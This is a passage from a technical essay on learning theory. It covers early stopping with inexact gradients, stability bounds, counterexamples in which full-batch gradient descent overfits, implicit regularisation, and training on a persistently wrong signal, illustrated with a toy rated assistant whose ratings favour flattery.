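Viewing training this way lets us apply existing results from optimisation theory to learning from examples, without changing the algorithm. These results describe what happens when gradient descent receives inexact gradients, whatever the cause of the error.

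In the toy run, the first training gradient is (−1, −0.2). The population loss is lowest at a flattery weight of 0.5 instead of 2, so its gradient at the same point is (−1, −0.05). The gradient error is the difference, (0, −0.15), and it stays the same at every step because the two losses have the same curvature. This error constantly pushes the flattery weight up, which is harmful only once the weight passes 0.5.

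When every step uses the same n examples, sampling errors tend to persist from step to step, so they may not cancel out over a run. (Random mini-batches add a second kind of error that is partly new at each step.) Increasing n shrinks the sampling errors, but not the error from a wrong training signal.

### The usual route to a guarantee

Learning theorists more often split the excess risk into three parts. With w* again standing for the weights with the lowest population loss,

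L(w_T) − L(w*) = [L(w_T) − L̂(w_T)] + [L̂(w_T) − L̂(w*)] + [L̂(w*) − L(w*)]

The middle bracket involves only the training loss, and if training starts from zero, the basic inequality shows that it is at most ‖w*‖²/(2ηT). The last bracket is also easy to bound, because w* doesn't depend on the sample, and the average loss of fixed weights over n examples is typically within about 1/√n of its expected value.

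The first bracket is harder to bound because w_T depends on the same examples as L̂, so w_T could be the weights for which those examples are most misleading. The standard remedy is to bound the gap between L and L̂ for every set of weights in a ball at once. For linear models with convex losses, *Thinking Outside the Ball* (2022) gives a bound of this kind that doesn't depend on the number of weights. An algorithm that stays in a ball of radius b and gets close enough to the lowest training loss there has excess risk of order b/√n.

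The remaining quantity, the radius, could come from the displacement bound in the training log, √(2ηT·L̂(w₀)), but that bound grows with training time. The first bracket is then of order √(ηT/n), while the middle one falls like 1/(ηT). Balancing the two gives a training time of order n^(1/3) and an excess risk of order n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. At a rate of 1/√n it would take only four times as many, but getting that rate requires a ball that doesn't grow during training. In the three-part approach, finding such a ball takes a separate and often laborious proof. Stankewitz and colleagues get both the radius and the excess risk from a single estimate of the gradient error.

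### From one step to many

Their proof starts with a single update. Suppose the population loss is convex and smooth and η is small enough for the gradient descent lemma to hold. Smoothness limits how far L(w_{t+1}) can lie above the straight-line prediction made at w_t, and convexity limits how far L(w_t) can lie above L(w*). Adding the two inequalities gives

L(w_{t+1}) − L(w*) ≤ ⟨∇L(w_t), w_{t+1} − w*⟩ + ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖²/(2η)

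The update rule says that ∇L(w_t) equals (w_t − w_{t+1})/η − e_t. After substituting this and expanding the squares, the last term cancels:

L(w_{t+1}) − L(w*) ≤ (‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖²)/(2η) − ⟨e_t, w_{t+1} − w*⟩

Apart from the final term, this is the inequality behind the basic inequality, with the population loss in place of the training loss. Averaging it over T steps cancels the intermediate distances again. Because L is convex, the average of the weights w₁ to w_T, written w̄_T, has a population loss no higher than the average of their losses. For a run that starts at zero,

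L(w̄_T) − L(w*) ≤ ‖w*‖²/(2ηT) − (1/T)·Σ⟨e_t, w_{t+1} − w*⟩

The first part is an optimisation term, which shrinks as training continues. The second is an error term. In the toy run both are easy to calculate:

| Steps T | ηT | Optimisation term | Error term | Bound | True excess risk of w̄_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.208 | −0.027 | 0.182 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
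| 100 | 50 | 0.013 | 0.168 | 0.181 | 0.063 |

After six steps the error term is still negative, because the flattery weight has been below 0.5 for nearly the whole run and the faulty gradients have been moving it in the right direction. By step 100 the optimisation term is almost zero and the error term makes up most of the bound.

People usually keep the last weights from a run rather than the average. Stankewitz and colleagues also cover the last weights, by adding error terms that compare them with the weights from earlier steps. This introduces an extra factor of ln T.

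### How wrong the gradient can be

Outside toy examples, e_t is unknown, but the error term is at most the average over t of the product ‖e_t‖ ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖. So it is enough to bound the size of the gradient error and the distance from each iterate w_{t+1} to w*.

Suppose no input vector is longer than 1 and the loss changes by at most G per unit of change in the model's prediction. Then each example's gradient has length at most G. For weights chosen before the sample is drawn, the average of n such gradients is typically within about G/√n of the population gradient. The weights on the training path depend on the sample, so here too the proof needs a bound that holds for all weights in a ball at once.

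The tool for this is called Rademacher complexity. Give every example a random sign, plus or minus, and then look for weights in the ball that make the signed average of the gradients as long as possible. If even the best choice leaves the average short, then no weights in the ball can line up with the accidents of a sample by very much. Let M be the smoothness of the loss as a function of the prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the ball of radius R around zero satisfies

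‖∇L̂(w) − ∇L(w)‖ ≤ [8√2·(G + MR) + G√(2 ln(4/δ))]/√n + 4G·ln(4/δ)/n

This formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the result also covers kernel methods, which are linear models on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. It would also cover a neural network in which only the last layer is trained, as long as the loss meets the result's conditions and the features stay fixed and bounded.

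The argument depends on the smoothness M. The method comes from *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018), which also shows its limits for functions that are not smooth. One such function is the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. It outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. The paper shows that even for a single ReLU, no bound on the gradient error can be independent of the dimension in the worst case. A dimension-independent bound becomes possible again under an additional assumption about the distribution of the data.

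### Keeping the path inside the ball

The bound on the gradient error gets worse as R grows, so it is useful only if the training path stays inside a ball of known size. Plain gradient descent does not enforce this. Some analyses add a projection, which moves the weights back to the edge of a ball whenever a step takes them outside. Paik and colleagues do so for Poisson regression, where the curvature of the loss is unbounded outside a ball. But projection is an explicit constraint, and the question here is what limiting training time can do without one.

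The one-step inequality answers this as well. No weights have a lower population loss than w*, so its left-hand side can't be negative. Rearranging gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨e_t, w_{t+1} − w*⟩

With exact gradients, the distance to w* would never increase. With errors no longer than ε, it can increase only slowly. If η is at most 1 and every earlier point is within a distance D of w*, summing over the steps so far shows that the next point satisfies

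‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w*‖² + 2ηT(D + G)ε

The argument uses induction to avoid circularity, since the gradient error is bounded only inside the ball and the path stays inside the ball only if the gradient error is bounded. The starting point, zero, is inside the ball. If every point so far is inside the ball, the bound on the gradient error applies to each of them, so by the inequality the next point is inside too.

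Suppose ‖w*‖ = 1, G = 1 and ηT = 10. Stankewitz and colleagues set R to three times the length of w* (or to 1, if that is larger), so the ball has radius 3 and contains every point within D = 2 of w*. The squared distance to w* is at most 1 + 60ε. The induction works if this is at most D² = 4, which requires a gradient error ε of at most 0.05. If training ran twice as long with an error of 0.05, the bound on the squared distance would rise to 7, and the proof would no longer show that the path stays in the ball.

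Displacement and excess risk are therefore harder to separate than steps A and B suggest. Short training keeps the weights in a region where the gradients computed from the sample are nearly correct, and those gradients in turn keep the weights in that region.

Stankewitz and colleagues point out that if something other than early stopping kept the path in a fixed ball forever, their bound would give no reason to stop, because the optimisation term would go to zero while their limit on the error term stayed at order 1/√n. They consider this implausible as a description of learning. The toy run supports their doubt, since its excess risk rises from 0.0002 at step six to 0.111 at step 100 even though its weights stay within 2.24 of zero. A bounded path keeps the error term finite, but stopping at the right moment can still reduce the actual risk by a large factor.

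### The theorem

The full result requires independent examples, inputs no longer than 1, and a loss that is convex, never steeper than G and smooth with constant M. Some weights w* of finite length must minimise the population loss. Training starts at zero, takes at least three steps, and uses a step size no larger than 1 or 1/M. The relationship between inputs and outcomes doesn't have to be linear, because the theorem compares the trained model only with the best linear one. If the sample is large enough that

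√n ≥ 90·ηT·(1 + G)(M + G)·√ln(4/δ)

(and √n is at least √ln(4/δ), which matters only for very short runs), then with probability at least 1 − δ

L(w̄_T) − L(w*) ≤ ‖w*‖²/(2ηT) + 180·max(1, ‖w*‖²)·(M + G)·√(ln(4/δ)/n)

For the last weights, 425·ln T replaces 180.

Training time affects the bound for the averaged weights only through the first term, which shrinks as training gets longer, and through the condition on n, which sets a maximum training time. The bound is therefore lowest at that maximum. The maximum is proportional to √n, which makes the lowest bound proportional to 1/√n. Analyses of ridge give the same rate, and no method can improve on it for squared error under comparable assumptions. Stankewitz and colleagues say that nobody has established whether the rate is the best possible for the wider class of losses in the theorem.

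The longest allowed training time depends on n, δ, G and M. For logistic loss, G and M are fixed numbers, so this stopping time can be computed before the run, but evaluating the guarantee still requires assuming a value for ‖w*‖. For squared error, G grows with the radius of the ball, so the stopping time also depends on ‖w*‖. For exponential loss, which older classification methods use, G and M are both e^R.

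### Twenty-two million examples

Suppose the rated assistant has a filter that predicts whether a rater will approve of an answer, using logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1. Then G is 1 and M is 1/4. Suppose also that the best weights have length 1, and that we take ten steps of size 1 and want 95% confidence. The condition on the sample size becomes √n ≥ 2,250 × 2.093, which requires about 22 million examples. At that size, the optimisation term is 0.05 and the error term is 0.10, so the excess risk of the averaged weights is at most 0.15. The bound for the last weights is 0.59.

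After 22 million examples, the theorem's bound on excess risk is 0.15, which is still worse than a bound that holds with no training. Smoothness limits the excess risk of the untrained model to (M/2)‖w*‖², which is 0.125 here. Weights of length 1 can't move any prediction outside the range from 27% to 73%, so training could not have reduced the loss much. The untrained model's loss of 0.69 isn't comparable with 0.15 because it is the total loss, much of which would remain even with the best weights.

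Larger samples do eventually help. For the same filter, the longest training time that the theorem allows and the bound at that time are:

| Examples n | Longest allowed ηT | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 7.1 |
| 1 million | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| 22 million | 10 | 0.15 |
| 5 billion | 150 | 0.01 |

With the same w*, confidence and training time, the exponential loss would require far more examples, about 2.5 trillion, because of its constants.

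Most of the 22 million examples are needed because the bound on the gradient error was simplified. To get a compact statement, Stankewitz and colleagues replace it with an expression that is about seven times as large for this filter. With the original bound, the same induction needs only about 208,000 examples, roughly a hundredth as many, to keep the gradient error below 0.05. The path then stays within 2 of w*, the error term is at most 2 × 0.05, and the total is again 0.15.

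A different kind of guarantee needs much less. Paik and colleagues keep the inputs fixed and consider only new outcomes for them, as if a second group of raters judged the same answers. The gradient error e is then the same at every set of weights, as in the toy run, so the proof requires neither a ball nor an induction. The basic inequality leads directly to

excess risk ≤ ‖w*‖²/(2ηT) + (ηT/2)·‖e‖²

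In this bound, more training increases the effect of the gradient error. For the filter, the bound is 0.15 with 117 examples and a training time of 6.7. It falls to 0.01 with about 26,000 examples, whereas the theorem for new inputs needs 5 billion for the same value. But this bound covers only the fixed training inputs, so a designer can't use the 26,000 figure to predict how the filter will treat answers outside the training set.

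With 10,000 examples, the theorem's training time of 0.21 is not a practical guide, because the optimisation term alone is 2.4 at that time and the bound is far from describing what the model does. The dependence on n is more useful than the constants. If a team has used held-out data to find a good training time on a small sample, the theorem suggests trying about twice that time on a sample four times as large. The new time still needs to be checked, since the best training time for a particular problem can grow at a different rate.

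### Simulations

Stankewitz and colleagues also simulated problems with 100 dimensions, 1,000 training examples and a known w*, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They used a logistic loss for predicting numbers and the exponential loss for classification. The inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, and the outcomes were noisy.

In the first experiment they held the step size fixed and tracked the distance from the weights to w*. It grew large over many steps, as they expected from the theory. They describe the path as unbounded, but this can't be literally true for the logistic loss. That loss has a minimum on any sample, which limits how far gradient descent with small steps can move. The distance to w* must therefore level off eventually, though perhaps at a large value. The toy run follows the same pattern on a small scale. Its weights start 1.12 from the best ones,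 come within 0.04 after six steps, and are 1.49 away after a hundred.

The second experiment varied the step size and the number of steps, and measured the excess risk of the averaged weights on separate test data. Excess risk stayed roughly constant across combinations with the same product ηT, which supports treating this product, the training time, as the quantity to tune. This is a mild test, though, because the problems were linear and the losses convex. The Gaussian inputs had no maximum length, so these runs fall slightly outside the theorem's assumptions, but the pattern apparently doesn't depend on a strict limit on input length.

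### Faster rates and stopping times nobody can compute

The 1/√n rate requires very few assumptions about the problem. Wu and colleagues get faster rates for logistic regression by assuming Gaussian inputs and a correct logistic model. Suppose the variance of the inputs in the i-th direction is i^(−2), and the true weights have finite length and lie mostly in the high-variance directions. Their bound then shrinks like n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many examples rather than four times as many. They also cover true weights of infinite length, which Stankewitz and colleagues exclude by assuming that w* exists. With the same input variances, one such case has a rate of n^(−1/3). All of these rates require stopping at a step that depends on the true weights.

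A more general way to get fast rates is to examine only the models near the best one, instead of a whole ball. The classical version of this method assumes that a model's excess risk over the best one in a reference class is at least some multiple of the squared distance between their predictions. Early stopping can violate this assumption. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2023), in *The statistical complexity of early-stopped mirror descent*, give a two-weight example in which the reference class is a ball of radius 1 and the true weights lie outside it. They ran mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that can measure distance in other ways, and stopped when the training loss matched that of the best weights in the ball. Some of the 100 runs stopped outside the ball at weights with a lower population loss than any inside it. Their excess risk over the ball was therefore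 negative, which violates the assumption, so the classical proof doesn't apply.

Kanade and colleagues replace that assumption with a condition on the trained model itself. Its training loss, plus a multiple of the squared distance between its predictions and those of the best model in a reference class, must exceed that best model's training loss by at most a small allowance. The trained model may lie outside the class. The researchers prove that mirror descent meets this condition when stopped at a suitable time. They then use the condition to derive fast rates for bounded data and strongly convex losses such as squared error, without assuming that a linear model is correct.

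Wegel and colleagues sharpen this approach for linear regression with Gaussian noise and fixed inputs. They give a maximum number of steps and prove that, with high probability, at least one model on the path up to that point has low risk. The maximum depends on the step size, the desired accuracy and the assumed size of the true weights, so a designer willing to assume that size can calculate the maximum in advance. But the best step before the maximum can depend on the noise and the true weights, and the theorem doesn't specify it.

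## What random mini-batches add, and where the guarantees fail

The guarantees so far assume that every step uses the gradient over all n examples. That takes a lot of computation, so developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from one randomly chosen example or a mini-batch of several. Single-pass SGD uses each example once and then stops, while multi-pass SGD goes through the same examples repeatedly.

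### Fresh examples and repeated ones

The gradient from one example is typically about √n times as far from the population gradient as the full-batch gradient is. But the full-batch error hardly changes from step to step, so its effect on the weights over T steps grows like T, whereas independent single-example errors partly cancel and their total effect grows like √T. After n steps the two effects are about the same size. Single-pass SGD still has the better guarantee, because its current weights depend only on examples it has already used, so the error from the next example can't be correlated with them.

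To turn this into a bound, let g_t be the gradient from the example at step t, and expand the squared distance to w* as in the proof of the basic inequality. On average over the next example, g_t equals ∇L(w_t), so for a convex loss the product ⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ is on average at least L(w_t) − L(w*). If no example's gradient is longer than G, the remaining term, η²‖g_t‖², is at most η²G². Summing over a run that starts at zero gives

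expected excess risk of the averaged weights ≤ ‖w*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

With T = n and the best step size, the right-hand side is G‖w*‖/√n. The argument doesn't require smoothness, a ball or a limit on the number of weights. For the filter that predicts raters' approval, where G and ‖w*‖ are both 1, the bound guarantees an average excess risk of at most 0.01 with 10,000 examples. The full-batch theorem needed 5 billion examples to reach 0.01, although its guarantee holds with 95% probability and this one holds only on average.

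The argument fails at the start of the second pass, because by then the weights depend on every example. After that, part of the gradient error is the same persistent sampling error that full-batch training has.

### Replacing one example

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved a bound that covers repeated passes over the training data. They imagine running SGD on two training sets that differ in one example, picking examples in the same order, and ask how far apart the two sets of weights can drift.

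Most steps use an example that both sets contain. If its loss is convex and smooth with constant M, and η is at most 2/M, such a step never increases the distance between the runs. Least squares shows why. Along each axis, the step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηs, which lies between −1 and 1. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2G·ηT/n, and since the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, the two models' losses on any input differ on average by at most

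2G²·ηT/n

When the step sizes vary, ηT is their sum. Learning theorists call a training method algorithmically stable if replacing one training example changes the trained model's losses only slightly. Stability limits the generalisation gap, which is the population loss minus the training loss. One run trained on the replaced example and the other did not, so the difference between their losses on that example is, on average, the generalisation gap.

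With G = 1, a training time of 100 and 100,000 examples, the expected gap is at most 0.002. This bound is measurable because it uses only the step sizes, the number of examples and G, with no guess about w*. Full-batch gradient descent has the same bound for smooth convex losses. With full batches, the replaced example contributes to every step, but with a weight of only 1/n.

A small gap doesn't mean a good model. An untrained model has an expected gap of zero. To bound excess risk, one has to add the training loss that the run leaves behind. For the averaged weights, Hardt and colleagues halve the stability term, and the total is

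‖w*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + G²·ηT/n

If ‖w*‖ is 1 and the run takes a million steps (ten passes over the 100,000 examples) of size 0.0001, the bound is about 0.006. Most of that comes from the first term, so somewhat longer training would improve the bound.

A ridge penalty also makes training stable. With a penalty of strength λ, every shared step pulls the two runs closer, and the bound on the gap becomes 2G²/(λn) however long training lasts (G must now include the penalty's gradient). Setting λ = 1/(ηT) gives the early-stopping formula again.

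Without convexity the bound is much weaker, because a step on the same example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + ηM. With a constant step size, these factors can compound to nearly e^(M·ηT), which is about 10⁴³ if M is 1 and the training time is 100. Hardt and colleagues get a usable bound by shrinking the steps at least as fast as c/t, for a constant c, and by noting that the two runs are identical until they reach the replaced example. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound grows like T^(Mc/(Mc+1))/n. With c = G = 1 and one pass over 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.009 if M is 1 and 0.41 if M is 10. After ten passes with M = 10 it is 3.3, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1.

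### Gradient descent against SGD in linear regression

Neither early-stopped gradient descent nor SGD is always better, even in linear regression. Wu and colleagues (2026) compare full-batch gradient descent at its best stopping time with single-pass SGD whose step size shrinks during the run. They construct a problem with one informative direction, of curvature n^(−0.9), and at least n² very flat directions that carry no information. The excess risk of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2), so halving it takes at least 32 times as many examples. The excess risk of SGD falls like (ln n)/n.

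Gradient descent does badly here because each example has a distinctive pattern in the flat directions. It uses the same examples at every step, so it can fit their outcomes partly by adjusting weights on these patterns, which leaves less error to correct along the informative direction. With 10,000 noise-free examples, even a fully trained model leaves about 28% of the informative weight unlearned. Single-pass SGD uses each example only once, so it doesn't repeatedly fit the same patterns.

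However, this advantage appears only with enormous samples. At n = 10,000, SGD with the theorem's step sizes leaves on average about 87% of the informative weight unlearned, because one pass is too short. By a rough calculation, SGD would overtake gradient descent at around 10³⁰ examples.

Gradient descent does at least as well as SGD, up to a constant factor, when the curvatures fall off quickly and without large gaps. For any threshold μ, the curvatures below μ must add up to at most a constant times μ times the number of curvatures above μ. Power laws i^(−a) with a above 1 satisfy this condition, and the fingerprint problem violates it. When the condition holds, gradient descent can be much better than SGD, because it can keep training after one pass, while SGD runs out of examples. For example, if a is 2 and the true weights are only weakly concentrated in the steep directions (r = 0.1),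 a thousand times as many examples reduce the worst-case risk by a factor of about 7 for gradient descent and at most about 4 for SGD, apart from logarithmic factors.

### A convex problem that full-batch training overfits

Hardt and colleagues' argument requires the loss to be smooth. If the loss has a kink, two runs with nearly identical parameters can lie on opposite sides of it, receive very different gradients and move apart. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, used this instability to construct a convex problem that SGD learns but full-batch gradient descent overfits.

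Each example in their problem carries a random list of zeros and ones, with one entry per weight. A one means that lowering the weight raises the loss on that example, and a zero means that it doesn't. There are so many weights, at least T·2^(n+5), that more than T of them can be expected, by chance, to have a zero in every training example. Amir and colleagues call these the bad coordinates. Lowering them doesn't raise the training loss, but lowering any one of them has an even chance of raising the loss on a new example.

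Two more terms in the loss steer gradient descent to the bad coordinates. One is a very small slope, chosen so that its average over the training set pushes a weight up only if every example has a zero in that coordinate. After the first step, the bad coordinates are slightly above zero and all the other weights slightly below. The other term is the value of the largest weight, if positive. Its gradient acts on one weight at a time, so each later step pushes a different bad coordinate down by η. After T steps, about T weights have each moved by η, a total distance of about η√T. The training loss hardly changes, but the loss on new examples, which was almost as low as possible before training, rises by at least about half that distance.

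The construction doesn't work against single-pass SGD, because no single example reveals which weights have a zero in all of them.

Amir and colleagues prove that the excess risk of gradient descent on such problems is at least of order

η√T + 1/(ηT)

until it reaches a constant. An upper bound by Bassily and colleagues has the same two terms plus ηT/n. To get the excess risk down to ε, η√T and 1/(ηT) must both be of order ε or less, which takes about 1/ε⁴ steps. SGD needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million steps against 10,000, ignoring constants.

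Training time alone therefore no longer determines how well a run does:

| Step size η | Steps T | Training time ηT | η√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | 100 | 0.01 |

The run with the largest steps can overfit badly, while the one with the smallest steps has a good guarantee if n is large enough. The weights stay within a distance of 1 from the start throughout, so bounding displacement isn't enough to prevent overfitting either. Step B of the argument, that bounded displacement keeps excess risk small, is false for convex losses in general.

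Adding a ridge penalty doesn't remove the problem. Amir and colleagues show that gradient descent with the penalty and a standard schedule of shrinking step sizes still needs about 1/ε⁴ steps. The exact ridge solution would do well on new data, but gradient descent has to get very close to that solution before it does well too. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (2021) extends the lower bounds to every method that uses only full-batch gradients.

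### How far the counterexample reaches

Later papers constructed similar problems with far fewer than 2ⁿ weights. Schliserman (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, uses only about n² weights. Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, uses a number proportional to n, as long as T is at most of order n³. Many modern models have more weights than examples, so size alone doesn't rule the problem out. Livni's theorem guarantees an excess loss that doesn't shrink as n grows, but the guaranteed amount is tiny, with a leading constant of 1/139,264. All these problems also contain what amounts to a coded message that steers training to the wrong weights, and there is no reason to expect one in an ordinary set of ratings.

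SGD's guarantee against overfitting fails once it repeats examples. In *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) construct a problem in which a second pass raises the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. The step size is the best one for a single pass, also of order 1/√n. During the first pass the weights can store a record of the training set, which can then cause overfitting through the gradients of the second pass. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk has the same order as Amir and colleagues' rate for full-batch training.

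Vansover-Hager and colleagues also construct a problem on which single-pass SGD has small excess risk but does badly on the examples it trained on. Because this makes the generalisation gap large, the success of a single pass can only be explained by each example being new when SGD uses it, not by stability.

The remaining term in the upper bound, ηT/n, covers the error from training too long. For general convex losses, there is a reason to stop even if something else keeps the weights in a fixed ball, whereas Stankewitz and colleagues' bound for linear models gave none in that case. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, build a problem with 6n weights, confined to a ball of radius 1, in which the only set of weights that minimises the training loss does badly on new data. Any run that gets within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum also fails. For gradient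 descent, they prove an error of order √(ηT/n^1.5), which reaches a constant when the training time ηT is about n^1.5. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, nobody knows the worst case between a training time of 10,000, where the upper bound becomes useless, and 1 million, where the proven failure begins.

### Why linear models with smooth losses escape

The filter and the toy assistant are safe from these constructions for two separate reasons. When the loss is smooth, a tiny movement changes the gradient only slightly, so a minute slope can't redirect every later step. The stability bound then loses its η√T term, leaving only ηT/n. Livni notes that it is still an open question how gradient descent performs on smooth losses when ηT/n is not small.

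Linearity helps even when the loss has kinks. The gradient of a linear model's loss on one example is always a multiple of that example's input. If every training input has a zero in some position, training never changes the corresponding weight, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero on the bad coordinates. More generally, *Thinking Outside the Ball* uses its bound on the gap between training and population loss throughout a ball to replace the harmful η√T with η√T/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, the 1 in the top row of the table becomes 0.01, and about 1/ε² steps are enough again. The proof shows that gradient descent stays close to a path that depends only on the population.

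### No fixed penalty explains SGD

Although early stopping is very similar to ridge in least squares, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) prove in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* that no fixed penalty added to the loss can explain SGD's behavior on every problem. For essentially any penalty, there is a convex problem in which SGD ends at weights for which some other point has a lower penalty and no higher training loss.

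The basic example has two weights and a loss whose minima include every point (α, 1) with α at least 0. A run with very small steps ends at about (0.19, 1) rather than at (0, 1), the minimum nearest to the start, because the valley is skewed and the first steps drift sideways as well as upwards. A second loss without the skew also has minima at both points, and the run on that loss ends at (0, 1). A penalty that explained both outcomes would have to assign the same value to the two points and no lower value to any point between them. A strongly convex penalty such as ridge cannot meet both conditions, because it always assigns a lower value to some point between two points of equal value.

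These losses are smooth, and the same example applies to full-batch gradient descent, so assuming smoothness doesn't avoid the problem. The result is compatible with the exact penalty for least squares, because the strength of that penalty in each direction depends on the curvature of the training data. It also doesn't affect the stability bound, which doesn't rely on a penalty. The point (0.19, 1) is only about 2% further from the start than (0, 1).

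Dauber and colleagues then let the penalty depend on the distribution the data come from, but not on the particular sample. In their construction, each example pushes its own small group of weights in one of two directions at random, and both directions lead to the same loss. The final weights therefore depend on many random choices, and no strongly convex penalty can favour all the possible results. Other penalties may do so, but they leave so many equally good solutions that choosing freely among them could lead to overfitting on some other problem.

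### The penalty that comes from finite steps

There is one more implicit penalty, and it depends on the step size and not on when training stops. Gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, keeps adjusting its direction as the gradient changes. A finite step holds its direction until the end. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculate the difference. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, gradient flow over a time η moves the weights by

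−η∇L̂ + (η²/2)H∇L̂ + smaller terms

Gradient descent makes only the first of these movements. To imitate it, a flow needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L̂ to cancel the second term, and this is exactly the downhill direction of (η/4)‖∇L̂‖². Gradient descent therefore stays closer to the flow on the modified loss

L̂(w) + (η/4)‖∇L̂(w)‖²

than to the flow on L̂ itself. In the toy run, one step leaves 50% of the evidence weight's distance to the minimum. Ordinary gradient flow over the same time would leave 61%, and flow on the modified loss leaves 54%.

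The penalty favours paths through regions where the loss is less steep. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't stop a model from reaching the lowest training loss, but it can change which minimum the model reaches. Barrett and Dherin fit a single data point with a model that multiplies two weights together, which gives a curve of minima. Larger steps led to minima with shorter weight vectors. On image classifiers, they found that larger step sizes went with smaller gradients and better test accuracy. Explicitly adding the penalty to the loss also improved test accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused some of the gain. Their theory covers full-batch training at moderate step sizes.

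*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) applies the same method to SGD. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), each SGD step penalises the squared gradient of its own batch. This penalty need not vanish at a minimum of the training loss, because the batch gradients can be sizeable even though they cancel there. For Adam, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds a related term involving the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The term's sign depends on Adam's settings and the stage of training, but it usually works against reducing that sum, so developers using Adam can't count on finite steps to favour flatter regions.

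## When the training signal itself is wrong

Step C of the argument assumes that early stopping still helps when raters reward the wrong thing, an error that more examples can't remove. Early stopping does help when the loss is convex and smooth, and there is a formula for when to stop, but it requires a number that nobody can determine from the training run.

### A push that doesn't average out

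Write K for the intended loss, v for the weights that minimise it, and D for the distance from the starting weights to v. Training follows the signal's gradient, which differs from ∇K by an error e_t:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η(∇K(w_t) + e_t)

Suppose the error is never longer than b anywhere on the path. (In earlier sections b was a distance. From here on it is the size of this error.) The one-step lemma that Stankewitz and colleagues use for sampling errors holds whatever the source of the error, so it applies to K too. If K is convex and smooth with constant M, and η is at most 1/M, averaging the lemma over T steps gives

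K(w̄_T) − K(v) ≤ D²/(2ηT) − (1/T)·Σ⟨e_t, w_{t+1} − v⟩

Each product in the sum is at most b times the distance from the weights to v. An exact gradient step on K would never increase that distance, and the error adds at most ηb per step, so the distance stays below D + bηT. Therefore

K(w̄_T) − K(v) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + bD + b²ηT

This is a calculation from the lemma and not a theorem in Stankewitz and colleagues' paper. The first term falls with training time and the last one rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

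ηT = D/(√2·b)

The bound is then (1 + √2)bD, or about 2.4bD. If the error doubles, the best training time halves and the guaranteed loss doubles.

In the toy run, the designers want weights of (1, 0), but the collected ratings favour (1, 2). The gradient error is (0, −0.2) at every step, of which 0.15 comes from the unrepresentative sample and 0.05 from raters' general preferences. With b = 0.2 and D = 1, the formula gives a training time of 3.5, or seven steps. The intended loss is 0.5 at the start, 0.018 after seven steps and 0.2 after full training. Seven steps is therefore a good place to stop, although the bound guarantees only 0.48. Collecting more ratings would at best lower b to 0.05 and the bound to 0.12.

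No stopping rule can guarantee that the intended loss ends up much less than bD above its minimum. Suppose the intended loss falls with a constant slope of b almost all the way from the start to v, and the error exactly cancels that slope. The training signal is then flat, so the weights never move and the intended loss stays about bD above its minimum. The bound is therefore within a factor of about 2.4 of the best possible one.

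Stopping early doesn't always have the better guarantee, though. In *Accelerated gradient methods with absolute and relative noise in the gradient*, Vasin, Gasnikov and colleagues (2021) work out the effect of a constant error when training never stops. In a direction of curvature μ, the error shifts the end point by b/μ and leaves the objective b²/(2μ) above its minimum. If μ is the lowest curvature in any direction, this is also the largest gap that training to the end can leave. The bound for stopping early, 2.4bD, is smaller only if b/μ is more than about 4.8D, so the signal must be able to pull the weights nearly five times as far from v as they were at the start.

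### Why the training log can't supply b

The update uses only the sum ∇K + e_t, so a complete record of the gradients is equally consistent with perfect ratings and badly flawed ones, depending on what the designers wanted. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent on a strongly convex loss, with a persistent error and a suitable step size, converges normally to the wrong weights. The paper concludes that a stable training loss, small gradients and small updates can't guarantee that a model is close to the intended objective.

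Held-out data doesn't help if it comes from the same source. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts from real, correctly labelled chest X-rays, but selected the images so that every enlarged heart came from one type of X-ray view and every normal heart from another. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, which would have given an engineer no reason to stop training. Its accuracy fell to about 40% when the researchers swapped the views.

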